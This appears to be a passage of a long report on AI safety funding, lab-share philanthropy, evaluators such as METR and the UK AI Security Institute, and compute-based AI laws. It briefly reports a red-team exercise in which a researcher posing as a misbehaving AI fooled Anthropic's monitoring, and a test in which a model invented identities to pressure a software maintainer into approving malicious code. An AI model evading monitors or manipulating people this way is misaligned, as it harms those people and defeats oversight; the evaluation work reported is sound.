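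The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that received its stake in OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025, has already begun to spend. *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants* (Griffin, 2026) puts its 2024 grants at only $7.6 million. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, partly towards an earlier promise of $25 billion for curing diseases and "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for AI's risks. A billion dollars is less than 1% of the stake's 2025 value and about what OpenAI spends on compute in a week.

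Many of the grants announced so far have little to do with AI safety. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million for scientific datasets. The first community fund gave $50 million, including $40.5 million to 208 local organisations, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists another 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million. AI resilience is one of the Foundation's three priority programmes, but it is unclear how much of the $25 billion it will get.

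### How much might reach AI safety

Outside funding for AI safety is tiny by comparison. Coefficient Giving, probably the largest funder, gave about $46 million in 2023 and $336 million since 2014, according to the Longterm Wiki. (The wiki lists the $336 million as 12% of Coefficient's grants, implying a total of $2.8 billion. Pollard reports $8 billion, so the wiki's figures may be old or count fewer grants.) If all other funders together matched Coefficient in 2023, the total that year was about $90 million. If that has since doubled or quadrupled, it is now roughly $200–400 million a year. This excludes governments and the labs' own safety teams, which do most of the research.

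How much Anthropic's shares could add depends on three numbers:

yearly safety money = value of the shares × fraction given away each year × fraction that goes to AI safety

On a low estimate, AI safety would get $175 million a year. This assumes that only the employees' pledges and the company's match materialise, worth about $70 billion at the 23 November price, and that donors give away 5% of the money each year, with 5% of those donations going to safety. On a high estimate, AI safety would get $5.2 billion a year. This assumes that the founders' pledge and the Public Benefit Fund also materialise, bringing the total to about $262 billion, and that donors give away 10% a year, with 20% of those donations going to safety.

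The fractions are guesses, but even the low estimate would be a large addition to the field's funding. The high estimate is 13 to 26 times the field's current outside funding, though it would cover less than six weeks of OpenAI's compute bill. Donors could pay for far more researchers and evaluators than they do today, but they could not buy the position that Open Philanthropy had in 2017.

Forecasts for AI wealth as a whole are similar in scale. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects this wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated at least $37 billion. If 1% of either amount went to safety, it could match everything outside funders give now.

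Most of this wealth may go to the donors' other interests. AI workers gave $40 million to help farm animals after a podcast on the subject (Fore 2026, *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*). In July, Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, about three times the total of all the AI safety grants the wiki counts.

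Coefficient hopes to guide some of the new money. It changed its name in November 2025 to distinguish itself from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and now runs funds that other donors can join. It seeks donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year, a group that includes many Anthropic employees. Berger told an audience in July that Coefficient might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

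### Safety groups that live on lab shares

In 2017 OpenAI relied on Open Philanthropy for part of its budget. Many safety groups now rely, directly or through a funder, on the value of the companies they study. Stan describes independent scrutiny of AI as becoming a derivative of AI companies' valuations. A fall in those valuations would cut funding for that scrutiny.

Bass makes the harshest version of the charge. He alleges that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio and that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, depends on that money and so cannot let Anthropic fail. But the couple have not said which nonprofit holds the shares, which leaves a crucial gap in the allegation. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect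 its impartiality. In describing this policy, however, METR did not mention foundations that own shares in a lab.

Other groups are less strict. Epoch AI accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have no published policy on donations from lab employees, Transformer found. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

Which groups get funded is a bigger worry than bribery. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier development. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her because it serves Anthropic's interests. A funder can have other reasons to turn down a campaign group. But donors who believe in Anthropic's approach will naturally prefer safety work that Anthropic finds useful, even if they try to be fair.

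Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. He has argued for measures that let companies reduce risk without slowing down, and has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might review the company. The policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A nonprofit that owned no Anthropic shares could arguably meet that rule even if most of its donors were Anthropic staff.

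In October 2025 Coefficient acknowledged part of the problem, writing that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asking other donors to correct its blind spots. More donors would bring more opinions about what to fund, but they would do less to make the field financially independent, because many of the most likely new donors also got rich from Anthropic.

Moskovitz replies that he gave up any personal profit. In the week of the IPO he also said that Anthropic and every other frontier lab should "slow down and stop racing". His criticism is evidence against the idea that owning the shares keeps people quiet, though a billionaire who has already given his shares away risks less by speaking than a nonprofit that needs its next grant.

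The conflict also arises in Redwood's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, because the main donors to Redwood's funder had invested in Anthropic. A harsh report on OpenAI could help Anthropic by embarrassing a competitor, or hurt it by making the public more afraid of AI. There is no sign that the conflict affected Redwood's work, but readers would find the results easier to trust if some of the money came from people with no stake in either company.

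### Would a better forecast have changed the grants?

A funder who knew in 2016 that the cost of frontier training would grow 2.4-fold a year might have avoided labs, since any influence its donations bought would soon fade. But the same forecast is a good argument for paying early. A third of OpenAI's budget was about $10 million a year in 2017. Five years later, a third of its compute bill alone would have been around $600 million, if the bill grew steadily.

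The forecast should have made more difference to the terms of the grant. Anyone who expected OpenAI to need billions could have guessed that it would turn to investors, and that a board seat lasting a few years would end just as the hardest decisions began. Open Philanthropy could have asked for the right to name Karnofsky's successor, or for a say in any change to OpenAI's legal structure. It made the grant four months before the founders began to discuss a for-profit company, when OpenAI had less reason to refuse. Altman might still have said no, since he was not desperate for the money.

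The money could instead have paid for eight grants like the one to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or for 50 researchers at $200,000 a year for three years. But safety research was a very small field in 2017 and may not have had 50 more good people to hire. Training new researchers takes years, so an accurate cost forecast would have been a reason to start sooner.

Funders had one later chance to act on a good forecast. By late 2020 Open Philanthropy had Cotra's draft report, which predicted a billion-dollar training run by 2025 and was too high by only about a factor of two. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic the following year. Whether the report influenced him is not public, but buying shares was a sensible response to it, because shareholders benefit from the same growth that makes donations less important. However, the investment gave him only an observer seat, without a vote.

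## Organisations that never trained frontier models: MIRI, EleutherAI, METR and the UK AI Security Institute

Most of the safety groups that donors could still afford to fund did not try to build frontier models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on theory, the volunteers of EleutherAI borrowed chips, METR tested other developers' models, and the UK AI Security Institute relied on the government to pay for its staff and computers. Each plan depended on a very different idea of what advanced AI would cost.

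### MIRI and the case for needing little hardware

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, doubted that AI depended on large computers. In his 2008 book chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", he argued that the better researchers understood intelligence, the less computing power they would need to build it. He thought cheap hardware would mainly help people who didn't understand what they were doing, since they could use brute force instead. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that year, he argued that one small project could suddenly overtake everyone else.

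The argument was about what was possible, and it gave no budget or date that could be checked. If it was right, a small nonprofit could hope to supply the missing theory before anyone needed it. Companies instead took the brute-force route and paid far more for hardware than a small project could have. Yudkowsky did not conclude that the principle was wrong. In 2021 he criticised Cotra's forecast, arguing that the computation a brain performs is a poor guide to what AI will need, because better methods could change the requirement enormously.

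MIRI changed its plans for other reasons. MIRI (2018) announced that, alongside its older mathematical work, staff would pursue new research directions and write software to test their ideas. One aim was to replace gradient descent, the step-by-step correction of parameters that trains nearly all modern AI, with a method that would be easier to understand and to aim at a chosen goal. MIRI did not expect the results to compete with ordinary machine learning on efficiency.

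MIRI gave several reasons for the change: some of its researchers had new ideas, good engineers could now speed up work that had previously needed an unusual kind of mathematician, donations had grown, and machine learning was progressing alarmingly fast. None of these reasons depended on the price of compute, and MIRI was recruiting engineers, not raising money for a cluster. It thought that an AGI built on the principles of the systems of the time would be too opaque to align, so even free GPUs would probably not have persuaded it to train large models.

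In the same update, MIRI decided to keep most of its results private by default. It worried that a real theory of how to direct an AI might also help others build more powerful ones. Its researchers also said they thought more freely when they didn't have to check every idea for that danger first. MIRI expected the policy to cause substantial problems, including more trouble recruiting and raising money.

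At the end of 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on its new research directions, and its leaders began to look for more promising ones. In January 2024 it ranked its priorities as policy, then public communication, then research. By then it thought that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments should agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

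The rising cost of training may have affected MIRI indirectly. In 2018 MIRI hoped to pass its theory on to whoever was about to build AGI, ideally a security-conscious project. As training became more expensive, the likely builders narrowed to a few large companies committed to gradient descent, which had little use for an alternative. But MIRI's slow research progress would have been a good enough reason to change course even if training had stayed cheap.

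MIRI's current policy work relies on training being expensive. In late 2025 its researchers drafted an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost roughly half a million dollars. Inspectors can enforce such limits only if dangerous training needs hardware they can find. The draft would also restrict research on better algorithms, which makes sense if, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008, people with better ideas need fewer chips.

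### EleutherAI's attempt to repeat GPT-3

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI on Discord in July 2020, two months after OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. They wanted to reproduce the model and give it away, partly for safety reasons, because outside researchers could not study a model that OpenAI kept on its own servers. They needed to obtain about $5 million worth of computing once, for free, and to write the software and collect the text themselves.

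That was a reasonable view of what one GPT-3 cost. Google lent the group TPUs through a programme for researchers, and the cloud company CoreWeave later provided GPUs. In the table, training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, as for GPT-3.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute as a share of GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | 420 billion | 2% |
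| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | 402 billion | 5% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20.6 billion | 472 billion | 19% |

Training the largest model took 96 A100s about 1,830 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing time CoreWeave donated for that run was worth about $350,000. Testing and preparation took roughly another 920 hours on the same machines, so EleutherAI used about 1.5 times the computing time of its final run in total. That is far below the multiple of ten that Denain and Wu found at OpenAI, because EleutherAI was repeating a known method.

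EleutherAI never trained a model as large as GPT-3. Within six months of GPT-NeoX-20B, Meta and the BigScience project had each released one, so there was much less reason to train another. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August, using more than 60 times GPT-3's compute. Volunteers could get within a factor of five of the compute used for a two-year-old model, but to keep doing so they would have had to find a bigger donor every year.

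In 2023 EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute with paid staff and turned mainly to interpretability, alignment and evaluation. It still trains small models for experiments that need a full record of training. Its Pythia collection has 16 models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and 154 copies of each saved at different points in training. In a 2025 project with the UK AI Security Institute, researchers removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, which an outsider with only a finished model could not have done. The models still lacked knowledge of the subject after a good deal of further training meant to teach it.

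EleutherAI did not reach the model size it first planned, but the effort still produced something that safety researchers use. It continued to depend on hardware donated by companies that stood to gain from people using their chips.

### What METR pays to test a model

METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano founded in 2021, and became independent in 2023. It had no plans to train frontier models. Its work made sense as long as testing a model cost far less than making one.

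METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. To estimate the time horizon, METR writes or collects tasks, times paid people doing them, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results.

In a podcast interview, METR's David Rein estimated that METR paid people between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars for the main set of tasks (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). Creating the tasks cost more. METR allowed the agents about 8 million tokens per task, which Rein thought was at least ten times cheaper than hiring someone with the right expertise.

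Better models need longer tasks to test them. Rein's best guess, with low confidence, was that the time horizon was doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. Suppose METR wants 50 tasks, with three people attempting each at $150 an hour. This would cost $180,000 if each attempt took eight hours and $4.5 million if it took 200. In practice the longer tasks would cost even more, because people fail more often on them and experts are harder to find. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile of the charity, gives its whole 2025 budget as about $8.2 million.

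Cost is one problem with human comparisons, and finding people willing to work without AI is another. For a 2025 experiment on whether AI speeds up programmers, METR recruited about 40 developers, up from 16 in the original study, and cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the data had become unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The lower pay had also changed who took part.

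METR's other large expense is staff. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier labs, because the labs' arguments about safety depend increasingly on details of how they train their models. Cotra and Denain, two of the forecasters and analysts discussed earlier, now work there. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of three programmes in 2026, a total nearly double its previous budget.

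METR's money comes from donations and a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It turns down donations from employees of frontier labs but uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies. Its list of supporters includes the UK AI Security Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The absence of Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures from the list somewhat weakens Bass's claim that METR depends on Moskovitz's money, although the list ends with "many others".

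### The rising price of an evaluation

Other evaluators face higher bills too. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collected costs from published benchmarks. The middle column below shows the cost of running each test once. The last column shows eight times that cost, since a single run can be very misleading about an agent's reliability. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent might pass 60% of tasks in one attempt but only 25% if it had to succeed eight times in a row.

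| Evaluation | One run | Eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, everyday research tasks, most expensive setup | $2,829 | $22,600 |
| MLE-Bench, 75 machine-learning contests | $5,500 | $44,000 |
| PaperBench, reproducing 20 research papers | $9,500 | $76,000 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, nine models on nine benchmarks | $40,000 | $320,000 |

For comparison, Stanford's HELM project spent about $100,000 in 2022 to run 30 language models through 42 sets of questions, or about $3,300 per model. The agent leaderboard would cost $35,600 per model with eight runs. The two measure different things, so the tenfold increase is only a rough guide, but it suggests that evaluation costs have grown somewhat more slowly than frontier training costs.

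Part of the increase arises because shortcuts that work on ordinary question-and-answer tests save much less on tests of agents. Researchers found that they could cut the computing for question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order, because a few questions were enough to tell the models apart. With agents, the best comparable saving is a factor of 2 to 3.5, and Hugging Face found no general shortcut for tests that require the agent to train a model. In the extreme case of EleutherAI's Pythia models, evaluation can cost more than the original training because there are 2,464 saved copies to test.

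Some of the money spent on testing is wasted. On a test of web browsing, one setup scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. Labs, academics and auditors also pay separately for overlapping tests and rarely share the full results. If they shared them, outsiders could afford considerably more testing.

Whether these prices are high depends on who is paying. The eight-run leaderboard would take about 4% of METR's 2025 budget, but most academics have no budget for cloud computing. Anthropic, at its latest rate, spends $320,000 on compute in about four minutes. Funders have begun to pay for compute directly. Epoch AI, which also runs benchmarks, lists a $600,000 compute-only grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026.

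METR also saves money by getting free tokens. At Claude Opus 4.1's list price, a run that uses 8 million tokens costs between $120 and $600, depending on how many the model reads and how many it writes. Running a hundred tasks eight times each would cost between $96,000 and $480,000 per model, before discounts for repeated text. METR could pay that for one model but would struggle to pay it for every important release in a year.

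### What METR gets to see

As models became too capable for its tests to measure well, METR came to rely more on evidence from their developers. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days to run its own tests (METR, 2026). It based its judgement mainly on other material, including Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and what it already knew about earlier models. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text.

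Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Unless the report says otherwise, the companies withheld nothing from readers that was important to its conclusions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort.

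The assessment that METR published in November 2026 was different because it tried to establish how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which no outsider can measure by testing a finished product. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

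That comes to about half a person-year of staff time. Even at $500,000 a year per person, METR would have spent around $265,000 to study a company worth more than $1 trillion. Many foundations could afford that, but only Anthropic could provide the material.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could turn down individual requests and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models itself. METR could read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which expressed less certainty than the public version that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions.

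METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had reserved the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table describing in general terms what was missing. In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

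Anthropic's reason is plausible. Another lab could learn a lot from knowing which methods had worked, and METR does not want to speed up the race either. But the same argument applies to almost anything that would help outsiders judge how fast a lab is moving, so the most useful evidence is likely to stay private.

Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached any conclusion about it. The split would be some of the best evidence on whether Anthropic's spending at the frontier also pays for a lot of safety research, as its founders said it should.

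Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says the company has since begun to give a METR team access like an employee's, and that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that the company can still require redactions. They do not depend on Anthropic for their wages, but it is hard to call evaluators in that position operationally independent.

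### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It began as a taskforce with £100 million, when GPT-4's hardware had cost about $800 million to buy. The government was therefore paying for the ability to test frontier models, and nobody expected the institute to train one.

As of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year (roughly $88 million) and more than 100 technical staff. Its budget was over ten times METR's for the same year, but less than DeepMind spent on staff in 2016. Anthropic now spends the equivalent of the institute's annual budget on compute in about 19 hours. The institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but low for a frontier lab.

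The UK AI Security Institute can also use Britain's public supercomputers, which give it plenty of compute for testing. Hugging Face mentions a study in which the institute ran agents for millions of steps to see how much they improved with more compute, an experiment few academic groups could afford. The institute also built most of Inspect, a free evaluation program that METR adopted, so some of its spending makes testing cheaper for others.

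Testing very capable models brings the further expense of containing them. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that during one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of harm outside the test.

Although it was part of the government, the UK AI Security Institute started without any legal power to demand access to models. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major lab that had allowed it to do anything close to pre-release testing. Anthropic and OpenAI allowed such testing later that year. By then the institute could offer companies the government's expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, some of it secret, in return. Companies also had reason to stay on good terms with a state that might regulate them.

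### Access in place of capital

METR and the UK institute are now limited largely by access rather than capital. Both can pay for most of the tests they want to run, but neither could carry out the November assessment without a company's consent. EleutherAI is still limited by capital and depends on other people's chips. MIRI needs little capital or access for its policy work, but it has no inside knowledge of the systems it wants governments to stop.

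When an evaluator depends on access, the company it is examining can end the examination. METR could replace a donor who disliked its findings, but it could not replace Anthropic. METR notes that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

So far there is little sign that METR has lost access by criticising companies. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it drew too much from a small staff survey. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for eleven weeks. Companies that want to appear trustworthy gain more from an evaluator known to be blunt than from a lenient one. Anthropic and other companies have also promised, in a White House accord, to work with outside evaluators.

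However, that record covers only companies that agreed to take part, and a company with more to hide can decline. The Frontier Risk Report had four participants, none of them xAI or a Chinese developer. The accord lets each company choose its own evaluators. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) asks what meaningful independent evaluation would require, given that METR's access was still limited despite being among the best any outsider has had.

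With more money, METR could pay for its own tokens, build longer tasks and rely less on benchmark scores that developers supply. But it could not buy the right to publish what it saw at Anthropic, or to finish the compute check that the company dropped. A government could give evaluators both rights by law, for a tiny fraction of the price of a frontier cluster.

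## Laws that use training cost as a threshold, and the arrival of cheap capable models

Before a government can give evaluators a legal right to examine models, it has to decide whose models they can examine. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have mostly set a threshold for training compute, and two of their bills added one for training cost in dollars. They were relying on a forecast that any model dangerous enough to need such a law would be expensive to train. OpenAI's founders underestimated the cost of frontier AI, and legislators could turn out to have overestimated it if capable models become cheap.

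### Why legislators count operations

A model's training compute is easier to know in advance than its capabilities, though regulating capabilities would be more direct. Belfield points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, when someone may already have misused or stolen it. But a developer has to book its chips before a training run starts, and a cloud company can see the order. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have made operators of very large clusters identify any customer who used enough compute to train a covered model.

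A compute threshold also spares small developers. The few companies that Belfield expected to cross it would do so only once or twice a year, and compliance would cost them little compared with the training run.

The usual American threshold, 10^26 FLOP, appeared in an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The EU chose 10^25 FLOP. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, and one of 10^26 costs about $140 million.

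| Law | Which models or developers it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP, by presumption, and others the European Commission designates | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties if their revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
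| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Repealed and replaced in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same two tests as SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### SB 1047 and its price in dollars

The final text of SB 1047, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as estimated by the developer. Covered developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. One of the bill's sponsors was the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that lends its computing cluster to academics.

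The legislators did not mean to cover any existing model. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the threshold was about ten times the compute of the most advanced models of the time. The committee thought that GPT-4 probably could not cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage, but that a later model trained with 10^25 operations might. It also considered the possibility that models trained with 10^26 operations would turn out to be harmless and that testing them all would overwhelm the regulator.

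The bill therefore let a state agency change the compute figure starting in 2027, but not the $100 million figure, which would rise only with inflation. The committee noted that if the cost of a 10^26 training run fell below that amount and such models proved dangerous, the Legislature might have to pass another law.

This could have happened quickly. If chips gave 1.49 times as much compute per dollar each year, the price of a 10^26 run would have fallen from $140 million in September 2024 to below $100 million within a year and below $60 million by the start of 2027. The committee's version also capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, so the maximum fine would have fallen too.

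Fine-tuning raised a similar problem. Under the bill, someone who modified a covered model became responsible for it only after using 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee pointed out that OpenAI's models begin to behave differently after about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, while GPT-4's original training reportedly used 13 trillion. A person could thus change a model's behaviour for almost nothing, and the original developer would still be responsible for it. The final bill added a $10 million cost threshold for fine-tuning, but this did not solve the problem.

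Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. The message also praises California's AI industry, and trade associations had opposed the bill, so it is hard to know how much the argument about cost influenced him.

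### The laws now in force

In the EU, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes it does if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, text of July 2026). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, based on factors such as the model's number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

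California's second attempt, SB 53, became law exactly a year after the veto and has no threshold based on training cost. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model to publish a basic report on it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

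New York first used a spending threshold, then dropped it. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She thought it lacked specificity, and the amendments brought it into line with California's law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Falling training costs may therefore have had little to do with the change. DWT also warns that both state laws could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI.

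### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million paid for

Three months after Newsom's veto, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that did at least as well as the original GPT-4 on many standard tests. DeepSeek's technical report gives the chip-hours for each stage of training and prices them at $2 each. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed with slower connections to satisfy American export rules.

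| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This figure is the rental price for the final run. It excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek stated, earlier research and experiments. Buying the 2,048 chips at $30,000 each would have cost about $60 million, before servers and networking. If the final run used 10–23% of the lab's R&D compute, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, compute for the whole project cost roughly $25 million to $60 million.

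The $5.6 million figure is a poor guide to what it takes to start a lab like DeepSeek. It is much more useful for judging whether a law like SB 1047 would cover V3, because the bill's $100 million threshold applied only to the cost of training compute. V3 would have cost about an eighteenth of that amount.

DeepSeek kept the cost down mainly by using only part of the model at a time. V3 is a "mixture of experts": it has 671 billion parameters, divided into many small networks, and sends each token through only a few of them. About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. If every parameter had worked on every token, the same formula would give 6 × 10^25, well above the EU's line. (Such a model would probably also have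 been better, so the saving for a given quality is smaller than eighteenfold.)

The company also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which takes less memory and lets the chips work faster. Its engineers scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while calculating, which partly made up for the slow connections. They also trained the model to predict more than one token ahead, so that it learned more from the same text.

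Improving the finished model cost even less. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, using additional compute that it later said cost $294,000. It then trained several small models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1's help. This method, called distillation, trains a smaller model on a larger one's output and can pass on much of an ability without the compute originally needed to develop it.

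Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend. He estimated that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year and said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. As a competitor, he had reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but his argument fits the other evidence.

### How fast a given capability gets cheaper

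An H100-class chip costs its owner roughly $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed, so V3's $5.6 million can be compared with GPT-4's amortised $40 million. The cost of matching GPT-4 therefore fell about sevenfold in the 21 months between the two releases, or about threefold a year. If V3 was the better model, the cost fell somewhat faster.

Karpathy's cheap reproduction of GPT-2 in 2026 implies that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's data suggest that each year better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 and chips provide 1.49 times as much compute per dollar, which together would cut the cost about 4.5-fold. Prices for running models have fallen even faster, but these laws base their thresholds on the cost of training.

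If a model costs $100 million to train today and that cost falls threefold a year, an equally capable one would cost $33 million next year, $11 million the year after and $3.7 million in three years (100 ÷ 3³). At the slower rate of 2.5, it would cost $6.4 million in three years, and at 4.5, about $1.1 million. All of these are far below a $100 million threshold, so the conclusion depends little on the exact rate.

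Even without the dollar test, a compute threshold would miss capable models as training became more efficient. If better algorithms alone cut the compute needed threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, about as much as DeepSeek used for V3. This assumes that efficiency gains apply equally to every ability, and dangerous abilities may not follow the average.

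Open-weight models have also followed the frontier more closely. In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated that they were about a year behind the best closed models. A year later, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months. This matters for safety laws because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and no regulator can recall it.

### The same threshold catches too many models

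Cheap models fall below a fixed threshold, while the number of large models above it grows. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run each year, assumes that the sizes of other runs relative to the largest will roughly follow the historical pattern, and counts how many models exceed a given level. The first known model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The median projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

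The range is wide, from about 10 models to 80 for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030. In the lowest case, investment in the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion and only one or two companies keep up. Even then, a regulator who had expected a handful of models would have dozens. The count includes only well-known models and treats V3 and R1 as one, because both came from the same large training run.

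A large increase in the number of models would be less of a burden under the two state laws, because their heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue. The number of companies that train at this scale and have $500 million in annual revenue from any source should grow more slowly than the number of models. The EU, by contrast, initially presumes that every model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk.

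### Proposed repairs

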